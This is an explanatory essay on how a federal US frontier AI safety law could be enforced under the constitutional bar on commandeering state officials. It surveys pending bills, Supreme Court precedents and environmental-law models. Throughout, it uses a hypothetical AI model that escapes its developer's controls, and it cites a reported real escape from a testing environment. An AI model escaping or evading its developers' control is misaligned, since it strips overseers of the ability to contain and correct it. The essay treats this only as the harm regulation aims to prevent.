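# Who would enforce AI safety rules in the United States, given the constitutional limits on using state officials

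## What enforcing an AI safety rule takes, and who could do it

AI safety rules, as American legislators now write them, are legal duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. Legislators call these companies frontier developers and usually identify them by whether they have trained a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. The rules are meant to prevent large-scale harm, for instance from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or acts outside its developer's control. Most of the duties concern disclosure. A developer has to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, let outsiders check that it follows the plan, and report serious incidents to the government.

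The Constitution limits who can make a developer do these things. Congress may regulate AI companies but may not order state officials to police them, a practice lawyers call commandeering. A federal AI safety law therefore needs federal staff, states that agree to help, government-licensed private auditors, or some mix.

### An unreported escape

Suppose a developer in California has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and is using it inside the company when the model escapes the developer's controls. The developer learns of the escape and does not report it.

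The case is hypothetical, but real escapes have happened. In a July 2026 statement published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said an advanced AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. It is hard for outsiders to know how many other incidents have not become public. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen other organizations complained to Senate leaders that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Their letter, ARI (2026), gives no example, and the signatories were campaigning for binding rules, so it is more an accusation than evidence.

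### Four steps of enforcement

An enforcer first has to learn of the violation. This is the hardest part of the California case, because the duty to report is also the government's main way of finding out. A developer that stays silent breaks the rule and hides the violation at the same time. An enforcer would then need another source, such as an employee, an outside company whose systems the model reached, or an auditor who reads the logs. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The official in charge would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public, which is a weakness if an employee's tip is the only report.

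Europe already has a duty to report AI incidents, but its early record is not encouraging. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two incidents from 2026. OpenAI did not report the first, the RubyGems incident in May, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the second, a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain this. If so, better drafting would help, but it would do little about a company that understands its duty and ignores it.

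The enforcer next has to examine the evidence by reading the logs, questioning the engineers and perhaps testing the model. This takes a legal right of access and people who can understand what they find. Without enough of those people, the legal right can be useless. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing, to be done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. A developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's capacity to test models on time.

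Either the government or private firms could examine the labs. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the government do the main checking and accredit private verifiers, which it would send in when it has cause.

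Someone must then decide what the developer has to change. An examiner may conclude that the developer's containment was poor but have no power to require improvements. Under the proposal just described, CAISI could test a model but could not block its release. Requiring a change takes an agency with authority to issue an order, or a judge who grants an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it).

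The last step is to impose a penalty or order that the model be restricted or suspended. A fine punishes the California developer for not reporting and gives other companies a reason to report, but if the model is still running outside its controls, only the order deals with the danger.

There are four candidates for this work, and none is equally suited to every step.

| Step | Federal agencies | States enforcing federal law | States enforcing their own law | Private auditors |
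|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of a violation | Incident reports, tips, inspections | Copies of federal reports, if Congress allows it | Reports under state statutes, tips | Whatever turns up in a developer's records |
| Examining the evidence | Demands for documents, tests of models, examiners on site | Evidence-gathering in a lawsuit | State investigative powers | Access under a statute or contract |
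| Deciding what must change | Regulations and orders | A request to a judge for an injunction | State rules, or a request for an injunction | Recommendations |
| Imposing a penalty or a stop | Lawsuits for fines; emergency orders, if Congress authorizes them | Lawsuits for federal fines | Lawsuits for state fines | No power of their own; they can alert officials |

Several federal agencies could enforce AI safety rules. The FRONTIER Act would give the main role to the Commerce Department. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, that a Senate measure would instead have the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection and antitrust agency, enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies.

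### Federal power, state power and their officials

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, called enumerated powers, most of which are listed in Article I, Section 8. The list has no entry for safety or technology. The most important power for AI is the commerce power, which lets Congress regulate trade with foreign countries and among the states. The FRONTIER Act is written to fall under this power. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and repeats the phrase in several other definitions.

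States do not need such a grant. A state legislature can pass a law to protect its residents' health or safety unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prohibits it. The Tenth Amendment confirms that powers the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states remain with the states or the people.

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law "the supreme Law of the Land," and state judges must follow it even when it conflicts with their own state's statutes. When federal law displaces state law, this is called preemption. Congress could, for example, set one national rule for reporting AI incidents and bar the states from having their own.

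The Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, but federal and state officials still answer to different people. An examiner at the Commerce Department is a federal employee who answers, through a chain of superiors, to the president. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, holds office under state law and in most states answers to the voters. (The U.S. Attorney General, who heads the federal Justice Department, does not supervise state attorneys general.) So Congress can require the California developer to report the escape and direct the Commerce Department to collect the report. It can also allow California's attorney general to sue over a missing report, but it cannot order the attorney general to sue.

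### The law in December 2026

Congress has not passed a general safety statute for frontier models. At the federal level, testing relies on a voluntary framework that a June 2026 executive order called for. Binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Any duty the developer with the escaped model has today to report under a frontier safety statute comes from state law.

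### The FRONTIER Act

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, H.R. 9925, would impose federal duties on developers, which it sorts into three tiers. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's page on the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them. The money thresholds apply to the combined total for a developer and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months.

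| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk; hire an independent auditor every year; register and pay a fee; regularly summarize the risks from internal use for the government |
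| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), which assesses risk management continuously and reports at least every six months |

The yearly auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework, while the IVO, a private body with a federal license, judges whether the framework and the measures under it are good enough. By the IVO's standard, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill gives no formula for that comparison, so much would depend on the IVO's judgment. The LessWrong essay *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

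A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run the system. The Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for frameworks, license the IVOs and receive the incident reports. The Under Secretary could also raise the tier thresholds, but only Congress could lower them. This limit is odd because the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider more efficient algorithms and hardware, and greater efficiency is a reason to expect dangerous capabilities from training runs below the thresholds.

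The bottom tier is enough for the California developer. The bill's term "critical safety incident" covers theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer, and loss of control of a model. Loss of control counts even if it hurts no one. The developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred.

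Its lawyers could still argue that a model which got past one restriction and then stopped was never out of control, since the bill does not define "loss of control." They might also argue that a model used only internally is not a covered model, because a covered model has to be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce." This second argument looks weaker, since the incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use.

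The chance of discovering a violation depends on the developer's size. No outside auditor has a standing right to see the records of a developer in the bottom tier. A large developer would face a yearly audit, and a very large one would face review by an IVO with access to unredacted records and a mandate that includes internal use. A small, well-funded lab could therefore owe the same report as the biggest companies, with far less risk of anyone noticing if it didn't file.

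### Earlier and rival versions

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), was a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The draft based its thresholds on revenue alone, with a line at $500 million. *Congress moves at tech pace* objected that a well-funded lab with no sales could train frontier models and have no obligations under the draft. The FRONTIER Act closes that gap because its lowest tier has no revenue minimum and its upper tiers also count spending.

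The June draft would also have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act kept preemption in a different form. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill would bar states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and it targets the California, New York and Illinois laws.

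On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. The same day, three other House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published the outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), lists many of the same provisions as the FRONTIER Act: safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The three released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

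The SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act differ most clearly over the role of the states. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling," meaning that states could adopt stronger protections. For the escaped model, this difference could matter as much as any of the federal duties. California could keep its own reporting rule and its own officials to enforce it under the SAFE AI Act, while the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would leave the state's attorney general to rely mainly on whatever role the federal law gave the states.

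Neither bill is close to passage. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee the day it was introduced. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, was pressing in August for new language on containing models and for a September markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) still described AI bills as in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so unless Congress acts in the few weeks left, the sponsors of both bills will have to reintroduce them under new numbers.

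## The constitutional bar on ordering state officials to enforce federal law

The rule against commandeering protects state legislatures and state, city and county officials. The Supreme Court inferred the rule from the structure of the government, since no sentence in the Constitution states it, and first struck down a federal statute under it in 1992. A judge deciding whether an AI safety law violated the rule would reason from the leading cases, which concern nuclear waste, handguns, sports betting and child custody.

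### Nuclear waste: New York v. United States

In the early 1980s only three states had disposal sites for low-level radioactive waste, and the other states depended on them. In 1985 Congress passed a statute that made each state responsible for the waste generated within its borders. The plan came from the National Governors' Association, according to Justia's page on *New York v. United States* (1992), the case over the statute's constitutionality.

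The statute used money, access to disposal sites and liability to push states to arrange disposal of their waste. States with sites could add a surcharge to waste from other states, and the federal government passed part of the proceeds to states that met deadlines for making their own arrangements. States with sites could also charge more to states that missed the deadlines, and eventually refuse their waste. A state that still had no way to dispose of its waste by 1996 would have to take ownership of it if the producer asked, and would be liable for damages if it failed to take possession promptly.

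The Court upheld the surcharge and the limits on access because, if a state did nothing, those provisions burdened the companies that produced waste rather than the state's government. The Court struck down the ownership provision, 6–3. Congress could not have ordered a state either to take over private companies' waste or to regulate waste, so it could not make the state choose between them.

The federal government also argued that a strong enough national interest should justify an order to the states. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, replied that no interest is strong enough, and that Congress can regulate directly if a problem is that serious. A finding that frontier models could cause mass casualties would therefore help justify a federal AI law, but not an order requiring state officials to enforce it.

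Nor did it matter that New York had supported the statute. A state energy official had testified for it, and one of the state's senators had spoken for it on the floor. O'Connor's answer was that the division of power exists to protect individuals, so state officials cannot sign it away. Justice Byron White thought this let New York off a bargain after it had spent seven years sending its waste to other states. White had a point about fairness, but the majority's view is the law. The sponsors of an AI bill could have the endorsement of every governor, and an order to state officials in that bill would still be invalid. (A state can agree to help, as long as it remains free to refuse.)

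### Handguns: Printz v. United States

*New York* left room to argue that Congress could give orders to individual state officials, as opposed to state legislatures. The Court rejected that argument in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

The Brady Act of 1993 called for a national system of instant background checks on handgun buyers by November 1998. Until then, the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lived had to make a "reasonable effort" to find out within five business days whether the sale would be illegal. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued and won 5–4 in the Supreme Court.

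The government argued that the job was small, temporary and mechanical. It said Congress had made all the policy, and the sheriffs only had to look up some records. Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that the job could be free of policy decisions. A sheriff told to make a reasonable effort has to decide how many hours to take away from felony investigations, which is a policy decision. Scalia added that if the sheriffs really had no discretion, the intrusion would be worse, because they would be puppets of Congress. The majority also refused to weigh the burden on the sheriffs against the benefits of the background checks, holding that a law whose whole purpose is to direct state officials is unconstitutional however light the burden.

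The benefits of the background checks may have been considerable. Justice John Paul Stevens, in dissent, cited a Justice Department estimate that they had blocked about 6,600 gun sales a month between 1994 and 1996. The Court still struck down the requirement that local officers run the checks. So it probably wouldn't help a federal AI law to show that local police were the only people who could reach a data center quickly, or that Congress needed them only until a federal agency had hired its staff.

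### Sports betting: Murphy v. NCAA

In 1992 Congress barred most states from authorizing sports betting. It let the U.S. Attorney General and the sports leagues sue over violations, but did not make betting a federal crime. New Jersey legalized sports betting in 2012, and the leagues sued and won. In 2014 the state tried again by repealing its bans on sports betting by adults at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. A federal appeals court ruled that this repeal was also a forbidden authorization.

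The leagues' best argument was that *New York* and *Printz* involved orders to act, while this law only barred states from acting. The Court called that distinction empty in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). Justice Samuel Alito described a hypothetical statute that ordered states with legal betting to ban it and other states to keep their bans. Both orders would let Congress control what a legislature could enact.

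Under this ruling, Congress could not order Nevada to pass an AI incident-reporting law or forbid California to repeal the one it has. Congress can still preempt state laws, but Alito wrote that a valid preemption provision must regulate private actors. That test matters for proposals to suspend state AI laws.

The vote in *Murphy* suggests the rule is secure. The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) counts seven justices behind the central holding, and SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* lists Elena Kagan and Stephen Breyer among them, although Breyer had dissented in *Printz*.

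Dorf on Law's *The Political Stakes of Commandeering in Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) describes a view that would make those two votes consistent. Congress often has good reasons to leave enforcement to local officials, who are already in place, but it almost never has a good reason to make a state pass a law, because it can pass the law itself. Someone who holds this view can accept *New York* and *Murphy* and still think *Printz* was a mistake. For AI, the most contested part of the rule matters most, since a federal AI law would need inspectors and investigators far more than fifty new state statutes.

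### The Court's reasons and the dissents

The majority opinions rely mainly on history and structure. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress mostly had to act through the states and often could not get them to cooperate. The framers rejected a plan that would have kept this arrangement and chose one in which Congress makes laws for individuals. O'Connor concluded that Congress has power over people and not over state governments.

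Stevens concluded from the same history that Congress kept its old power over states. He argued that the framers gave Congress a new power over individuals because they wanted to strengthen it, and that nothing shows they took the old power away. Scalia replied that the framers copied many of Congress's old powers into the Constitution almost word for word, but not the power over states.

The practice of early Congresses supports the *Printz* majority better than the framers' writings do. In 1789 Congress needed jails for federal prisoners, so it recommended that state legislatures make theirs available and offered 50 cents a month per prisoner. When Georgia refused, Congress let the federal marshal rent a jail. But Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist* No. 27 that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would be "rendered auxiliary to the enforcement" of federal law. That passage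 persuaded Justice David Souter, who had joined the majority in *New York*, to dissent in *Printz*. Scalia himself called the historical practice "not conclusive," which seems right. Congress avoided giving orders to state officials for most of two centuries, but its reason could have been tact or the states' usual willingness to help.

A more practical argument is that voters should be able to tell whom to blame, as they can when Congress regulates directly. If Congress makes a sheriff enforce a federal gun law, buyers who are turned away may blame the sheriff for a federal decision. Stevens thought voters would not be confused, and pointed out that Printz and Mack had publicly denounced the Brady Act. But two sheriffs who took their case to the Supreme Court are not typical. A state employee who mishandled a federal AI incident report would have a harder time explaining to the public whose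 program it was.

The Court also objects to cost shifting. If Congress can make states pay for enforcement, it can take credit for a program without raising taxes to fund it. Stevens answered that Congress had dealt with this problem in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. The act lets any member object to a bill that would impose more than $50 million in unfunded costs on states, and Congress must then vote openly to go ahead. In the law's first year, the Congressional Budget Office found five bills over the limit. One failed, Congress softened three, and the fifth was a general increase in the minimum wage.

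The cost argument rests on a short record, but its bigger weakness is that it supports a narrower rule than the one the Court adopted. If money were the whole problem, Congress could fix it by paying the states. Souter would have taken roughly that approach, allowing orders to state officers but suggesting that Congress might owe fair value for their work. The majority's rule forbids such orders even when Congress covers the full cost.

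*Printz* also raises a concern about the president, who has the constitutional duty to see that federal laws are carried out. The Brady Act would be carried out by thousands of sheriffs whom the president could not appoint or fire. Stevens noted that the president has no more control over states that volunteer to carry out federal law. Scalia conceded this but thought the need for states' consent would keep Congress from using states this way very often.

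The Court also says the rule protects liberty, because dividing power between two levels of government protects people from both. Breyer questioned in his *Printz* dissent whether the rule has this effect. In Switzerland, Germany and the European Union, the central government makes many laws that the member states carry out, partly because people there believe this leaves local governments more independent. A central government that cannot use local officials has to hire its own, and Stevens predicted that the ruling would encourage Congress to "create vast national bureaucracies."

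Scalia answered that comparisons with other countries are useful for writing a constitution but not for interpreting one. That may be a good legal answer, but it does not show that Breyer was wrong about the effects. An AI law is a fair example of what Breyer and Stevens had in mind, because Congress has to build a larger federal agency if states decline to help. The European comparison is less helpful for AI, though, because the EU's AI Act gives many enforcement tasks to national authorities but leaves supervision of the most capable general-purpose models to the European Commission, acting through its AI Office. With so few developers to watch, a central office may make sense even in a system that usually relies on its member states.

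Stevens also asked what would happen in an emergency, such as an epidemic or a terrorist threat, if the country needed local officials before federal ones could arrive. The majority made no exception for emergencies. Most states would presumably help without an order, but a federal plan for containing an escaped model could not rely on their help.

### Federal duties that states still have to obey

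States are still generally subject to federal law. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the Court upheld a federal law that restricts the release of personal information from driver's license records, both by state motor vehicle departments and by private companies that obtain the data. The law governed how states handled their own data without requiring them to police how others handled theirs. Under *Murphy*, a law like this is not commandeering, because it treats states the same way as private parties that do the same thing.

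The Court relied on this principle again in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023). The Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978 sets rules for state custody cases that involve Native American children. Anyone who wants to put such a child in foster care over a parent's objection must first show active efforts to keep the family together. Texas argued that this commandeered its child welfare agencies. The Court rejected this argument 7–2 because the requirement applies to private parties as well as state agencies. The ruling suggests that a federal duty is usually constitutional if a private party could carry it out, since the duty then does not depend on the state's powers as a government.

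State judges are in a different position from other state officials because the Supremacy Clause names them. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), the Supreme Court held that Rhode Island's courts could not refuse to hear a claim under a federal price-control law. The Court applied the same principle in *Brackeen* when it required state courts to follow the federal act's preferences about where to place a child. It also upheld a requirement that state courts keep certain records and send some of them to the federal government. The first Congresses had given state courts similar duties in citizenship cases.

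Congress may sometimes require a state agency to consider a federal policy. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Court upheld an energy law that directed state utility commissions to consider federal standards for electricity rates. The commissions did not have to adopt the standards, and a state could avoid considering them by no longer regulating utilities. The Court has since read the case narrowly. In *Printz*, Scalia wrote that *FERC* would have been decided differently if the law had given the commissions duties beyond deciding cases and considering standards.

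Whether Congress can require state officials to report information remains unsettled. In *Printz*, the government pointed to several federal laws that require state or local officials to send information to the federal government. Scalia said these laws did not raise "the precise issue" before the Court, which was forced participation in running a federal program. O'Connor agreed that the question was open and gave the example of a law requiring police to report missing children to the Justice Department.

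A footnote in the same opinion is less favorable to Congress. Stevens had argued that if Congress can require a hospital executive to hand over information about a gun buyer, it should be able to require the same of a sheriff. Scalia replied that the sheriff's information belongs to the state, and that the sheriff has it only because of the office. Any report in a state agency's files likewise belongs to the state, and officials have it only because of their office.

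### The immigration cases

Courts now apply the rule most often in immigration cases. Many states and cities limit the help their police may give to federal immigration officers, for instance by refusing to keep people in jail past their release date. The second Trump administration has sued some of these governments and tried to cut off federal money to others.

In July 2025 Judge Lindsay Jenkins of the federal district court in Chicago dismissed the administration's suit against Illinois, Cook County and Chicago. The administration had argued that their policies obstructed immigration law and discriminated against the federal government. Jenkins held that the Tenth Amendment protects a state's decision not to help enforce federal immigration law, and that treating this decision as obstruction or discrimination would give the federal government a way around that protection. In November a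 federal judge in New York dismissed a similar suit over the state's limits on immigration arrests at courthouses.

Threats to withhold money can raise the same issue. In April 2025, Judge William Orrick in San Francisco temporarily blocked the administration from withholding funds from a group of cities and counties over their immigration policies. He relied partly on the limits on spending conditions and partly on the rule against commandeering, because the threat seemed designed to force local officials into federal service.

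In January 2026 Minnesota tried to extend the rule by asking a federal court to halt a large deployment of immigration agents, arguing that it was meant to coerce the state and its largest cities into dropping their policies. Judge Katherine Menendez declined to halt the deployment while the case continued. These decisions all come from trial courts, so they do not bind other courts. Together, they give a state solid protection when it refuses to help, but much less protection from what federal officers do without its help.

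The dispute over information sharing is the closest parallel to AI incident reporting. Section 1373, a 1996 statute, forbids states and cities to stop their employees from telling federal officials about a person's immigration status. The federal appeals court in New York upheld it in 1999, partly because it prohibited an action rather than requiring one. That reasoning looks weak now that *Murphy* has rejected the distinction. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 1373 could not override New Jersey's limits on sharing information, because it regulates governments and not private actors.

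### Sorting clauses in an AI law

The clauses below are hypothetical. Each would be part of a federal AI safety law that is otherwise valid.

| Clause | Likely result | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| State police must inspect data centers | Invalid | *Printz* |
| A state emergency office must receive incident reports | Very likely invalid | *Printz* |
| A state may not repeal its own AI safety law | Invalid | *Murphy* |
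| A state agency must forward incident reports it already holds | Uncertain | *Printz*, which left the question open |
| A state AI regulator must consider federal standards before setting its own | Probably valid, if Congress could have preempted the state's rules | *FERC* |
| A state university must follow the same rules as private developers | Valid | *Condon*, *Brackeen* |
| State courts must hear claims under the federal law | Valid, if they hear similar claims under state law | *Testa* |

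The inspection clause is the easiest to judge. Like the sheriffs, police would be investigating for a federal program, and inspecting a private company takes more time and judgment than checking records.

*Printz* also struck down the seemingly minor duty to receive reports. The Brady Act required gun dealers to send a form about each buyer to the local police chief or sheriff, and the Court held that Congress could not require those officials to accept the form or run the background check. A defender of the AI clause could argue that an office that only receives reports is not running a federal program. The defender could also point to a federal law, mentioned in Stevens's dissent, that requires states to set up emergency response commissions for releases of hazardous chemicals, since the majority declined to rule on laws of that kind. These arguments are not hopeless, but O'Connor's concurrence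 specifically lists accepting the forms as part of what made the Brady Act unconstitutional.

Congress could get some of the same benefit by regulating private companies instead. It could require each developer to send a copy of its report to the state's emergency office, though the office would be free to leave the reports unread. There is a little uncertainty about whether even this would be constitutional, because the Court in *Printz* did not decide whether gun dealers still had to send forms to sheriffs who would not accept them.

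The university clause is safe because it treats the university as a developer. It would become doubtful if Congress also required the university to audit other labs, unless private institutions had the same duty.

Whether a forwarding duty is constitutional could depend on its details. Sending an existing document to a federal office takes little work and doesn't interfere with the state's own decisions. If the state agency had to search its files, interview people or compile regular summaries, the duty would be more like the "reasonable effort" required of the sheriffs. *Brackeen* offers Congress only limited support, because the record-keeping it upheld was tied to the work of courts. A careful drafter would have developers report directly to the federal government instead of relying on this clause.

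### If the California developer stays silent

Direct reporting does not help when the developer reports to nobody. Suppose an employee of the California company tells the state's Office of Emergency Services, which already takes AI incident reports under state law, that the model escaped. Federal officials know nothing about it. The uncertain clause then matters a great deal, because the state's record of the tip may be the only evidence that anyone broke the federal rule.

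Congress could try to require the office to pass the tip on, but California would have a reasonable argument for refusing. Congress could not require the office to investigate the tip, the highway patrol to secure the company's servers, or the state's attorney general to file a suit. California could also forbid its employees to help. At the time of *Printz*, a Montana law of this sort barred the state's counties from regulating handgun sales.

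The bar on ordering state officials to enforce federal law does not protect the company. It would still have to file the federal report, and a federal agency with the necessary powers could demand its logs and sue it for a penalty without California's permission. If Congress allowed such suits in state court, a California judge could not refuse the case just because the claim was federal. California could decline to let its own staff help, but it could not stop federal officials from enforcing a valid federal law.

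California may well want to help enforce a federal AI law. O'Connor pointed out in *Printz* that sheriffs could keep running background checks voluntarily and that Congress could offer to pay states for the work under contract. Congress will have to get state officials' agreement in a similar way if they are to enforce the AI law.

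## Environmental law: states that run federal programs by agreement

States do most of the enforcement of federal pollution law. Their employees write permits, inspect plants and fine violators under federal statutes and Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) standards. The ban on commandeering prevents Congress from ordering them to do this, so Congress lets each state choose between running a program that meets federal standards and having the federal government run one there. Lawyers call this conditional preemption, and it is an obvious model to consider for AI.

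### Coal mining: Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this kind of offer in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A 1977 federal law set national standards for strip mines. A state that wanted to regulate its own mines permanently had to submit a program to the Secretary of the Interior and show that it had the laws, administrative capacity and technical skill to enforce the standards. If a state submitted nothing, or failed to enforce its program, the Secretary had to run a federal program there.

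A group of Virginia coal companies sued, and the state joined them. A trial judge ruled that the law interfered with Virginia's traditional control over land use by requiring companies to restore steep slopes to roughly their original shape. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the law.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion was based on the fact that the slope requirements applied to mining companies, not states. Virginia did not have to enforce them, spend anything or take part in any way, and if it stayed out, "the full regulatory burden will be borne by the Federal Government." The challengers argued that the threat of a federal takeover would force states to participate. Marshall answered that Congress could have banned state regulation of strip mining altogether, so it could also let states keep regulating it on federal terms.

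The Court endorsed this reasoning in *New York v. United States*. The mining law let a state do nothing, unlike the ownership provision in that nuclear waste case, and the federal standards would still apply to the state's mines. Marshall did not ask whether the Interior Department had enough inspectors to cover every state that might decline. The program's success depends heavily on the number of inspectors, even though the offer's constitutionality does not.

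### The Clean Air Act, step by step

The Clean Air Act of 1970 makes states a similar offer for regulating factories, refineries and power plants. The EPA first limits how much of a common pollutant, such as ozone or lead, the outdoor air may contain. It does not decide at this point which companies must cut their emissions.

Each state then has up to three years to write a plan for meeting the limit. The state can be stricter with power plants than with refineries, or the reverse, as long as its air meets the limit. The plan must include enforceable emission limits, and the state must show that it has the money, staff and legal authority to carry out the plan. If the plan meets the Act's requirements, the EPA must approve it. The plan's emission limits then become federal law as well as state law, and either government can enforce them.

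After approval, the state issues permits to build large new plants and to operate existing ones, and its inspectors check that companies follow them. Companies pay fees for their operating permits, and those fees fund the staff who handle the permits.

If a state submits no plan or an inadequate one, the EPA has two years to impose a federal plan. The Act also pressures the state in the meantime. After 18 months, a company that wants to build a large plant in an area with dirty air may have to arrange two tons of pollution cuts elsewhere for every ton it would add. Six months later, the state can start to lose federal highway money.

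In 1973 the EPA tried to go further by telling some states to set up car inspection programs and create bus lanes. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the agency, and when the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the government stopped defending its demand that states pass laws. The EPA could write its own plan for a state but could not force the state's legislature to do so.

### Water permits and lawsuits over a state's head

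Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage plant needs its own permit to discharge pollutants through a pipe into waters the Act covers. The EPA issues these permits unless the state has taken over the program. Even then, the EPA can block a state permit it considers too weak. It can also take back the whole program, though it almost never does.

Under both laws the EPA can act against a polluter in a state that runs its own program. For a violation of a state air plan, it must notify the company and the state at least 30 days before it sues. The Environmental Council of the States (ECOS), which represents the heads of state environmental agencies, says in *U.S. EPA Enforcement in Delegated States* (2026) that the EPA should act mainly when a state asks for help or fails to act in time, or when a case involves several states or the national interest. An escaped AI model would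 probably meet the last of these conditions, however the state responded.

Courts have disagreed about whether the EPA can seek a penalty after a state has settled. In 1987 a Missouri manufacturer, Harmon Industries, discovered that its workers had been dumping solvents behind the plant. It reported this to the state, which eventually settled without a fine. The EPA sought more than $2 million anyway. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the hazardous waste statute did not allow this, and three years later another read the same statute the opposite way. Congress could avoid the problem in an AI law by stating plainly whether a state settlement protects a developer from federal penalties.

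Private citizens can sue polluters too. Under both the air and water laws, they must first give the violator, the state and the EPA 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if the state or federal government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. They must also show a concrete personal injury, such as pollution that has kept them from swimming in a river they used to visit. Any civil penalty normally goes to the U.S. Treasury, but the court can make the polluter pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees.

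Citizen suits would be less useful against the California developer. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago company had failed for years to file required reports on hazardous chemicals. An environmental group sent it a notice, the company filed the overdue reports, and the group sued. The Supreme Court held that the group could not sue in federal court because nothing it asked for would remedy a past injury. An AI developer could do the same, waiting for a notice before reporting the escape. The notice would at least produce the report, but someone outside the company would first have to know about the escape.

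### Federal money and its limits

Congress can also offer states money with a requirement attached, called a spending condition. The main test comes from *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told the Transportation Secretary to withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost 7–2.

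The Court said that federal spending must serve the general welfare, and that Congress must state its conditions clearly enough for states to know what they are accepting. Conditions must also relate to the purpose of the money, and they cannot require a state to do anything the Constitution separately forbids. The offer also cannot be so large that it compels states to accept. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

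The Court first found a federal funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The Affordable Care Act required states to extend Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people with low incomes, to many more adults. A state that refused could lose all of its federal Medicaid money, which on average came to more than 10% of a state's budget. Seven justices found this coercive, and Chief Justice John Roberts called it "a gun to the head." The Court left the expansion in place for states that wanted it but barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid funds from the others. It did not say where between half of 1% and 10% of a state's budget the threatened loss becomes coercive.

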